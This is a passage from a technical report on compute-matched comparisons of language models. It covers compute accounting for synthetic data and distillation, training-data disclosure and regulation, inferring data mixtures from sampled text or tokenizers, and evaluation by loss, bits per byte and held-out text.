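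A much larger disagreement needs an explanation. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office (2025) gives a worked example of a model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the AI Office calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For 6ND to give the same total, the model would have needed about 110 trillion training tokens, three times the largest number in the other examples. Either the chips ran far below half their peak speed or they did work that 6ND leaves out.

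### Mid-training and later training

D should include the tokens from every stage of pretraining. For Olmo Hybrid, the version of Olmo 3 with recurrent layers, Merrill and colleagues ran mid-training twice, on two different sets of 100 billion tokens each, and merged the resulting weights. They then trained the merged model on another 100 billion tokens of long documents. These late stages used twice as many tokens as those of Olmo 3 7B, but this changes total compute by only 2 or 3%.

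Correcting the token count does not account for differences in how much the tokens improve a model. As with Olmo 3, mid-training raised Olmo Hybrid's mathematics score sharply, from 27.0 to 61.2, using about 3% of the compute. Two models' training compute could therefore match to within about 3% even if only one of them had any mid-training.

Chat and reasoning models also go through later training on instructions, human preferences or problems with checkable answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that instruction training added about 1% to the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, they estimate that later training made up about 20% of the total.

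In reinforcement learning, a model often generates its own training data, and 6ND includes the compute used to train on that data but not the compute used to generate it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and 10¹¹ to train on it, so counting only the training would leave out more than 99% of the compute.

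### Compute spent on making the data

During inference, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes or generates. This is enough to roughly estimate the compute used to make a corpus. The table illustrates this with invented but plausible quantities for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens.

| Cost | Assumption | FLOP | Multiple of the model's own run |
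|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | 1 |
| Trial runs to choose a mixture | 25 models with 150 million parameters, 15 billion tokens each | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.007 |
| Filtering | A classifier with 100 million parameters reads 15 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.06 |
| Synthetic text | A model with 70 billion parameters writes 300 billion of the tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.9 |
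| Synthetic text with selection | The same, but the developer keeps one sample in ten | 4.2 × 10²³ | 9 |
| Pretraining the writer | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 131 |

Small trial runs and filtering add little to the total compute, but full-size trials would add a lot. Each of Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter tests of a corpus used as much compute as the whole training run in this example.

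Including the compute used to generate the synthetic text nearly doubles the total, from 4.8 × 10²² to 9.0 × 10²² FLOP. With that much compute, a model of the same size could have trained on almost 1.9 trillion tokens of human text instead of 1 trillion. The added compute is realistic, since generating the rewritten text in Nemotron-CC took about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP by the same rule, not counting the compute used to process the original pages.

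### Which costs to charge to the model

Erben and colleagues recommend not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic text. Once the text exists, any number of developers can train on it, just as they can train on human text without counting the effort of writing it. Counting this compute would also be difficult, because developers often cannot tell which web pages a model wrote, or which model wrote them. UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated model answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. The compute used for a sample also depends on how many other samples the developer discarded, so it could differ by a factor of 100 between two identical texts.

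The argument for counting the compute used to generate synthetic text is that developers could otherwise leave out part of the compute used to make a model. If the 70-billion-parameter model writes text specifically for the small one, the 4.2 × 10²² FLOP used to generate it are as much a part of making the small model as its own training. The AI Office accepts this argument in part. It counts the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples, when deciding whether a model crosses the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It does not require developers to count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, train the model that wrote the data, or run failed experiments.

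A regulator may need such a compromise, but it works badly for comparing models. Suppose two developers train identical models on the same trillion tokens. The developer that generated the synthetic tokens and kept them private would report 9.0 × 10²² FLOP. If the other somehow obtained a public copy, it would report 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

Counting all of the writer's pretraining compute toward the small model makes sense only if the writer had no other use. Dividing that compute equally among 100 models would add 6.3 × 10²² FLOP to each, still more than the small model's own training run used. But the writer may also serve millions of paying users, and there is no obvious way to divide its pretraining compute among all these uses.

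Whether to count the compute used to produce synthetic text should depend on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer who can download the text needs to know only how much compute training on it will take. Someone who wants to know how much compute it would take to make the small model from nothing has to include the compute used for the model that wrote the text. For a claim about architecture, adding this compute to the totals does not help if the models train on different text. If both architectures train on the same text, the compute used to produce it cancels out.

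### Distillation as compute that arrives through the data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The outputs can be ordinary text, as in the example above, or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Either way, the student benefits from the teacher's compute, but 6ND gives the same figure as it would for training on human text.

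Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, wrote the full cost as

C ≈ 3F_S D_S + F_T (a D_S + 3b D_T).

F_S and F_T are the operations that the student and teacher need for a forward pass on one token, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they were trained on. Setting a to 1 adds the compute for the teacher's outputs to the student's total, and setting b to 1 adds the compute for the teacher's training. If the 70-billion-parameter model supplied probabilities for all 1 trillion of the small model's training tokens, the outputs would add 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times the compute of the small model's own training run.

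Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. When they didn't count the teacher's compute, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training for the same compute, up to a limit that rose with the student's size. When they counted all of the teacher's training compute toward a single student, ordinary training always gave the lower loss. Distillation therefore saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses.

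The teacher's compute is also a poor measure of how much the student gained. In the same experiments, better teachers produced better students only up to a point, after which the students got worse. All of these models trained on one corpus, C4, so the teachers had not learned from better data than the students. A commercial teacher may have had private data and extensive later training, and could help a student much more.

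Some of a model's training compute can also come from the weights it started with. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. If a developer continues training such a model, calculating 6ND for only the new tokens leaves out the compute used in the original pretraining, which the AI Office counts.

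### The 2026 dispute over distillation

In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the providers' terms. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development and called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data.

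Chinese officials had already answered similar complaints at talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

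The public evidence does not settle how much distillation explains. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but the jump in Olmo Hybrid's mathematics score shows that a little well-chosen text late in training can have a large effect. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out months after the original R1 and could have helped only later versions. Measuring distillation's share would require training the same model with and without the American outputs and comparing the scores.

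Distillation can require very little compute from the student's developer. Reuters describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. This extra training would have used almost no compute compared with pretraining either model.

A claim that a lab reached a score with little compute may therefore be true of the lab's own run but still misleading. If the model learned from a stronger one, the result shows what a developer can do with little compute once the stronger model exists. It does not show that the architecture or training method is equally efficient without a teacher. The developer of the strongest model cannot count on the same reduction in compute, though it might still gain something by distilling its own earlier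 models, since some of the student models trained by Busbridge and colleagues outperformed their teachers. An accusation of distillation does not prove that the lab's methods are no more efficient than others, because the lab may also have improved them.

### What to record

Before calling two models compute-matched, record the following for each, and write "unknown" rather than zero where the developer has not disclosed a figure:

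- active and total parameters;
- tokens in every stage of training, including repeated text and merged runs;
- sequence lengths and the type of attention;
- chip hours and chip type, as a check on 6ND;
- any starting weights, and the compute that produced them;
- later training, including practice material that the model generated for itself;
- the number of synthetic tokens, the model that wrote them and the share of samples that the developer discarded;
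- compute spent on filtering and trial runs;
- which of these costs the reported total includes.

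## Finding out what each model was trained on

Judging how much two models' training text differs requires knowing each model's data mixture, how it was filtered, how much of the text was synthetic, and the order in which the model was trained on it. A few developers publish enough to work this out. Most publish much less, and the model itself may then be the best remaining evidence.

### Degrees of openness

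In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 base models, or groups of related models, against 24 requirements about pretraining. These include stating the corpus size, giving each domain's share of the corpus and releasing the training code. The table uses their scores where they exist.

| What the developer has published | Example | Score out of 24 | What an outsider can do with it |
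|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus and the code | Olmo 3; Marin 32B | 17; 16 | Count the mixture, search the text, train another model on it |
| Shares of broad categories | Llama 3.1 | 8 | Compare the shares, but not the sources behind them |
| A token count and a general description | Qwen 3 | 5 | Estimate training compute |
| A size band, or nothing | GPT-6 Astra | Not scored | Very little |

Marin is an open project that documents its training runs in detailed retrospectives. Falcon Mamba scored 7, much closer to Qwen 3's score than to Olmo 3's. A comparison of Falcon Mamba with Olmo 3 can use only what both developers disclosed, however open Olmo 3 is.

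Being able to download a model's weights reveals little about its training data, though people often call such models open. Of the 27 open-weight entries in the audit, 23 had a published corpus size and none met the requirement for domain shares. Even the broad categories in Meta's report on Llama 3.1 did not meet it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The 14 entries that Islam and Zaman class as reproducible all came with enough material to rebuild the corpus. Only three of them, including Olmo 3, also met the requirement for domain shares, but an outsider can calculate the shares for the others by rebuilding the corpus.

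A report on an earlier model is a poor guide to a later one with the same name. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 for its first models to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Meta listed Llama 1's data sources and the share of each, but gave only broad categories for Llama 3.1. According to Stanford HAI, it released no technical report for Llama 4.

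Islam and Zaman gave no credit for partial answers, and they credited an older document only if the developer had said that it still applied. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a developer disclosed nothing on the subject. They drafted the scores with GPT-5.6, and then both of them checked every one.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good example of what a leading developer now discloses. OpenAI describes the training text as a "large-scale, multilingual mixture of publicly available data", material from partners, synthetic data and human-written text. It reports a total of more than 10 trillion tokens but does not say what share came from each source. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl.

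The document is more useful on synthetic data. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as models that generated some of the training data, and says it also used specialised internal and third-party models. It does not say how much text these models generated, so nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the compute used to generate it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies and reported an average of 40.7, down from 58 in 2024.

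The index changed between editions, so the drop in scores is not a like-for-like measurement. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, many became stricter, and the 2025 list includes four companies that the index had never scored before, which did badly. Companies also cooperated less: 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. Still, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, with Meta losing 29 and Mistral 37.

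Training data was among the most opaque areas. Twelve of the questions concern how a company acquired its data. Another five concern the data's size, languages and domains, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether they could replicate it. The table gives the percentage of points each company earned, with training compute for comparison.

| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute |
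|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92 | 0 | 22 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58 | 40 | 100 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33 | 20 | 22 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33 | 0 | 11 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 20 | 44 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 17 | 0 | 11 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
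| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 31 | 15 | 26 |

Data properties matter most for comparing models, and that column has the lowest average. A score of 20 there means one point out of five, which Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned by stating the size of the corpus. So only IBM and possibly Writer gave an adequate account of the domains in their data. AI21 Labs disclosed nearly everything about where its data came from but earned no points for disclosing how much of each kind it used.

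The scores partly reflect how much work each company put into responding to the assessment. Companies could reply to their first scores with corrections and new information, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

### Why developers keep their data secret

Competition is the reason companies defend most openly for keeping their training data secret. When xAI sued California over the state's training data law, it argued that datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later told the court that developers spend significant time and money to find high-quality data.

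IBM told the index that Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pretraining run. Matching two models on the compute of the final run would leave out data processing, the largest item in that budget.

Copyright is another reason developers don't disclose their training data. Several face lawsuits over the text they trained on, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues think such suits discourage disclosure, since a list of sources could help future plaintiffs. Anthropic and Google have also cited security as a reason to withhold some kinds of information. A list of crawled websites could conceivably help someone plant text for a model to learn, but it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from knowing what share of the data is code or books.

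Critics reply that secrecy is mostly a choice. Wan and colleagues point out that IBM earned every point for data on the transparency index while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, although all three face similar pressures. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and such companies score much higher on the index than those that sell to consumers, so the pressures may differ.

CAIDP, an advocacy group critical of xAI's lawsuit, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works that it took from other people. The Knight Institute, another critic, argues in an appeals court brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large developers control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

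### What the European Union requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

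Developers have to follow an official form, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) rules out a full account of the mixture. It states that the form does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources". The fields themselves confirm this:

- For the amount of text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.
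- A developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that medium, and need not give its size.
- For licensed data, a developer answers whether it has any and whether they are text, images, audio or video.
- For websites that it crawled itself, a developer must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content.
- For synthetic data, a developer must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated them.

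Olmo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B would both fall in the form's middle size range for text. So would a model of the same size trained on 2 billion tokens, with about 1/3,000 of their compute. The form doesn't show whether a named dataset makes up 4% of the public data or nearly all of it. It also combines all stages of training, so a reader can't separate pretraining data from data used later. The section on removing illegal content specifically excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable, and no other field covers it.

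The list of domain names could reveal the most, because a researcher could visit the sites and sort them by type. It would still leave out pages that the developer got through a public dataset such as Common Crawl. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, Trinity College Dublin, 2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. Most had named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated versions they used. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published a month later, lists only types of site, such as research repositories and government resources.

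Public summaries of training content have become common. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five in January 2026, none from a major provider. By 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seemed to lack a required one. The lab grades each summary, and GPT-6 Astra's received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to small or openly developed models, such as the Swiss model Apertus and those of the French company Pleias.

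Enforcement has only begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The requests also cover copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stricter enforcement might lead developers to list domain names, but it can't make them disclose shares that the form doesn't require.

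### What California requires

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 and, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), requires a "high-level" summary of the training datasets covering 12 categories of information. These include the data's sources, when they were collected and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026).

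In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. The judge criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and in July CAIDP expected a decision later that year.

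Even if the law survives the appeal, it probably won't reveal a model's data mixture, because a developer can describe its sources at a high level without saying how much text came from each. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues more broadly that both the European and the Californian rules leave the practices and standards behind a dataset hidden. This is a serious gap for comparing models, since a change of filter alone can move a benchmark score by several points.

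### Inferring the mixture from generated text

A base model learns to imitate its corpus. If it did so perfectly, and someone let it write thousands of documents with no prompt, the share of code among those documents would match the share of code among the documents in the corpus. Liu and colleagues used this idea to fill gaps in the documentation of the 92 models in their statistical study. The method has four steps:

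1. Give the model only the special token that marks the beginning of a text, or the one that marks the end if it has no beginning token.
2. Let it write freely at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. Collect 5,000 to 10,000 texts.
3. Have another language model sort the texts into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing.
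4. Count the share of each category.

To check the sorting, a human annotator labelled 300 documents from real pretraining datasets. The agreement between annotator and classifier, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.746. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, a kappa of 0.746 means the two agreed on about 82% of the documents. Generated texts may be harder to sort than real ones, especially when a small model wrote them.

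Liu and colleagues also compared the estimated shares with the real ones for models whose data are public. For web text, the correlation was 0.916. The p-value they report implies a sample of about 28 models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.96. Features of style, such as words per sentence or the depth of the grammatical structure, matched the real corpora less well.

A high correlation shows that the method can rank models by their share of web text, but not that its estimates are accurate. If every estimate were half the true share, the correlation would still be perfect. Someone comparing two models can therefore say with some confidence that one was trained on a much larger share of web text than the other, but an estimate of 60% may be far from the true share.

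Document length can also distort the estimates. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 web pages of 1,000 tokens each and 10 books of 100,000 tokens each. Books make up half the tokens but only 1% of the documents, so a model trained on this corpus will rarely produce a book when it starts a new document.

The method needs a base model that anyone can run, because later training changes what a chat model writes without a prompt. The developer of a closed model may not let users sample without a prompt, so the method is least useful for models whose developers disclose the least.

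### Inferring the mixture from a tokenizer

A tokenizer can also reveal something about the text it was trained on. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The ordered list of merges therefore records which pair was most common at each step. Different kinds of text have different common pairs, so the order limits which mixtures of text the tokenizer could have been trained on.

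Here is an example with invented frequencies per 1,000 characters and only two kinds of text.

| Pair | In English prose | In code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 10 |
| Two spaces | 2 | 40 |
| "e" and "r" | 20 | 12 |

Let s be the share of code. Suppose that the tokenizer merged "th" first, then the two spaces, then "er". For "th" to come before the two spaces, it must have been more frequent:

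30(1 − s) + 10s > 2(1 − s) + 40s, so s < 0.48.

For the two spaces to come before "er",

2(1 − s) + 40s > 20(1 − s) + 12s, so s > 0.39.

Three merges already place the share of code between 39% and 48%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each adds more limits. The analyst has to recount the pairs after every merge and use sample texts that resemble the originals. Since the samples never match exactly, some of the limits will conflict, and the best estimate is the mixture that violates them least.

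This method can fail because developers often train the tokenizer on different text from the model, or reuse one from an earlier project. Olmo 3 and Falcon Mamba both use tokenizers from earlier projects, so the method would reveal almost nothing about their corpora.

### What inference misses

Small sources can have large effects and still be nearly invisible in a sample. The mid-training data behind much of Olmo 3's mathematics score were under 2% of its tokens. A source that supplies 0.1% of a corpus's documents would produce about 5 of 5,000 generated texts. Chance could easily make that 2 or 8, and the classifier would mislabel far more texts than that.

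The order in which a model saw its training data is also hard to recover. Text seen late in training tends to influence a model more than text seen early, so a small late source and a larger early one could have similar effects on its output. Examining the tokenizer doesn't help, because developers normally finalize it before training starts.

A text's domain also doesn't show where the text came from. A licensed newspaper archive and a crawled news site both look like news, and a web page rewritten by a language model may still look like a web page. Tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text can sometimes help, but they are mainly used to look for leaked test questions.

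Even accurate domain shares would not show that two corpora are similar. Nvidia trained all its 8-billion-parameter test models on data with the same domain shares, yet their average scores differed by up to 7 points.

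## Choosing a measure that treats both models fairly

When two models are trained on different corpora, which one scores better can depend on the text or questions used to evaluate them. Prediction loss works well for comparing models trained on the same corpus, because every language model is trained to reduce it and measuring it requires no questions, prompt format or scoring script. When the corpora differ, loss on held-out text from one of them favours the model trained on that corpus.

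### Loss across corpora

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained small models, each on one of three corpora, and measured their loss on held-out text from all three. One corpus was a version of the Pile, a mixture of web pages, academic papers, books and code, with copyrighted material removed. The table gives the loss per token for Mamba models with 421 million parameters trained on about 8 billion tokens.

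| Trained on | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on C4 | Loss on The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.66 | 4.02 |
| C4 | 3.31 | 3.17 | 4.13 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 3.70 | 2.75 |

Each model wins on its own corpus, with a loss 0.4 to 1.3 lower. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law predicts that doubling the training tokens of a model this size would lower its loss by only about 0.12. Any two of these models differ by at most 0.11 on the one corpus that neither trained on. Reporting loss on a developer's own validation text therefore gives its model a large advantage.

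More training does not remove the advantage of having trained on the corpus used for evaluation. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 528 models on six corpora and extrapolated their losses to unlimited parameters and tokens. The predicted loss on a different corpus often levelled off well above what a model could reach by training on that corpus directly. This happened even between two broadly similar mixtures, SlimPajama and the SmolLM corpus.

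Training loss can mislead within a single project too, if the data mixture changes. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) compares a new architecture with Olmo 3 7B. In the first stage of training, benchmark scores rose as the loss fell. In the second stage, lower final losses were associated with worse scores, possibly because the new mixture resembled the benchmarks less.

### Paloma and fit by domain

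An obvious remedy is to measure loss on many kinds of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark of 546 domains of English text and code, such as individual Reddit forums, fields of science and programming languages. They also trained six 1-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each, changing only the corpus. Three of the corpora contained only web pages from Common Crawl, and the other three added sources such as papers, books and code.

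The main measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss per token. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers, but on the arXiv papers in RedPajama its perplexity was 391,171, far worse than uniform guessing. Those papers contain a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset formulas, and C4's filters had probably removed nearly all such text. The other two web-only models also had high perplexities, 21,652 and 1,409, on Max, a programming language for music.

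An average over domains still depends on which domains are included and how they are weighted. Paloma samples about the same amount of text from each domain, and most of its domains come from outside Common Crawl, so its overall average puts models trained only on web text at a disadvantage. Weighting the average like a typical training corpus would reduce that disadvantage.

The choice of domain also affects which model perplexity predicts will do best on a benchmark. Across the six models, the rank correlation between perplexity and HellaSwag accuracy was −0.77 for C4 text and 0.94 for RedPajama text. Lower perplexity should go with higher accuracy, so the RedPajama correlation has the wrong sign. Six models is a very small sample, and Magnusson and colleagues found that even the models' benchmark rankings changed a good deal from one checkpoint to the next.

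### Bits per byte

Loss per token has another flaw, which appears whenever two models use different tokenizers. A tokenizer with longer tokens gives its model fewer predictions to make, but each one covers more text and is usually harder. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token).

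The loss here is in nats, the unit that comes from natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to bits. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes, while another has a loss of 2.2 and its tokens average 4.6 bytes:

2.0 / (0.693 × 4.0) ≈ 0.72,

2.2 / (0.693 × 4.6) ≈ 0.69.

The second model has the higher loss per token but predicts the text better.

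*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although it is often described as independent of it. Untrained models that gave every token the same probability differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text when they used two different published tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens. A tokenizer's vocabulary consists largely of common strings, so it makes common text more probable before the model has learned anything. The gap must shrink in training, since good models often score below 1 bit per byte. Still, the measure scores a model together with its tokenizer, so a test of architecture alone should use the same tokenizer for both models.

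A small lead in bits per byte is also a poor guide to benchmark scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's own text and the benchmark score was −0.30 for GSM8K, −0.28 for HumanEval and −0.22 for MBPP. These correlations are weak partly because the scores are noisy, varying little more between tokenizers than between repeated runs. Another reason is that bits per byte includes how well a model predicts the exact wording and format of an answer, while accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends only on which option the model ranks highest.

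### Newly published text

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) still uses Paloma, and reports results in both perplexity and bits per byte because the models it compares have different tokenizers. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the validation set from Olmo 3's training, which has 18,523 documents from C4, Dolma, The Pile and other collections. Both datasets are old enough that newer models may have trained on the same documents.

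Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, avoid most of this problem by collecting newly published text for each round. In the July 2026 round, they tested 80 base models on 14 categories of text with 500 samples each. They report a compression rate, where lower is better. The rate is bits per byte divided by 8, as a percentage, so 6.79% equals 0.54 bits per byte.

| Model | English fiction | News | Non-English encyclopedias | Mathematics papers | Python code | Average of 14 |
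|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.89 | 8.01 | 7.45 | 6.36 | 5.08 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.21 | 8.61 | 8.12 | 6.15 | 4.74 | 6.80 |
| Marin 8B | 9.91 | 8.02 | 10.45 | 6.44 | 5.46 | 7.16 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 10.27 | 8.55 | 10.60 | 6.64 | 5.40 | 7.39 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10.41 | 8.67 | 11.08 | 6.77 | 5.50 | 7.54 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are nearly tied on average, but Llama is better on fiction, news and encyclopedias, and Qwen is better on mathematics and code. Either could win by a clear margin on a test set that left out half the categories.

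Marin 8B is a useful comparison because, according to Marin, it has the same architecture settings as Llama 3.1 8B and uses the Llama 3 tokenizer. The two models perform about equally well on English fiction and news but very differently on encyclopedias in other languages, which account for more than half of the gap between their averages. Marin's early training used DCLM, StarCoder and Proofpile 2, which are collections of mostly English web pages, code and mathematical text, so a shortage of text in other languages probably explains the difference.

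Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 trained on nearly the same data but have different architectures. Olmo Hybrid is better in all 14 categories, and in 13 of them its lead is between 0.10 and 0.19 points. A difference in architecture or compute would probably produce an even lead like this, whereas a difference in data usually helps some domains much more than others. This is only a rough guide, because a corpus that is better in every domain could also produce an even lead.

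Across the 80 models, those that compressed scientific papers and code better tended to score higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This may be stronger than the correlations Schaeffer and Koyejo found because the 80 models range from under 1 billion to 36 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better on both measures. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe a similar case, in which two kinds of loss had a correlation of 0.989 across models of several sizes, but only 0.057 once they removed the differences between sizes. The MMLU correlation may therefore be of little help in ranking two 7-billion-parameter models that compress text about equally well.

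### Loss-to-loss laws

If two models have the same loss on one text, will they also have the same loss on another? Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that, for models trained on a given corpus, one loss predicts the other closely. They used a single architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then tested which parts of the training setup determine the relationship. They describe it with a shifted power law:

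L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

- L_x and L_y are the losses of the same model on two texts, x and y. For example, x could be held-out pages from FineWeb-Edu and y the correct answers to HellaSwag questions.
- E_x and E_y are the lowest losses on x and y that a model could reach by training on its own corpus with unlimited parameters and tokens. They depend on the training corpus as well as the test text.
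- K and κ are constants fitted to the results. K sets how steeply L_y falls as L_x falls, and κ sets how much the line bends. If κ is 1, the line is straight.

Suppose, using invented constants, that E_x = 2.5, E_y = 3.0, K = 1.2 and κ = 0.9. A model with a loss of 3.0 on x should then have a loss of 3.64 on y. If further training lowers its loss on x to 2.8, its loss on y should fall to 3.41. The model moves along a fixed curve as it improves. If a different training corpus raised E_y to 3.5, the loss on y would be 0.5 higher at the same loss on x for every model trained on that corpus.

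The experiments covered over 6,000 checkpoints. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama models (standard transformers) and Mamba models with 59 million to 420 million parameters, and added public GPT, Llama and Mamba models with up to 20 billion. For each setup, they plotted the losses at many points in training and fitted a curve. They then changed one factor, such as the corpus or the architecture, trained new models from scratch and checked whether they fell on the old curve.

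Changing the corpus moved the curve much more than anything else. The area between the old and new curves, measured in bits per byte, was 0.22 when the data changed, 0.02 for architecture, 0.01 for the tokenizer, and about 0.02 each for model size, training sequence length and optimiser settings. The largest models trained for the study show the same pattern. The table gives their loss per token on correct answers after about 8 billion training tokens.

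| Trained on | Five tasks, Mamba | Five tasks, Llama | MMLU, Mamba | MMLU, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 | 2.14 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | 4.70 | 4.68 | 4.51 | 4.46 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 | 5.04 | 5.33 |

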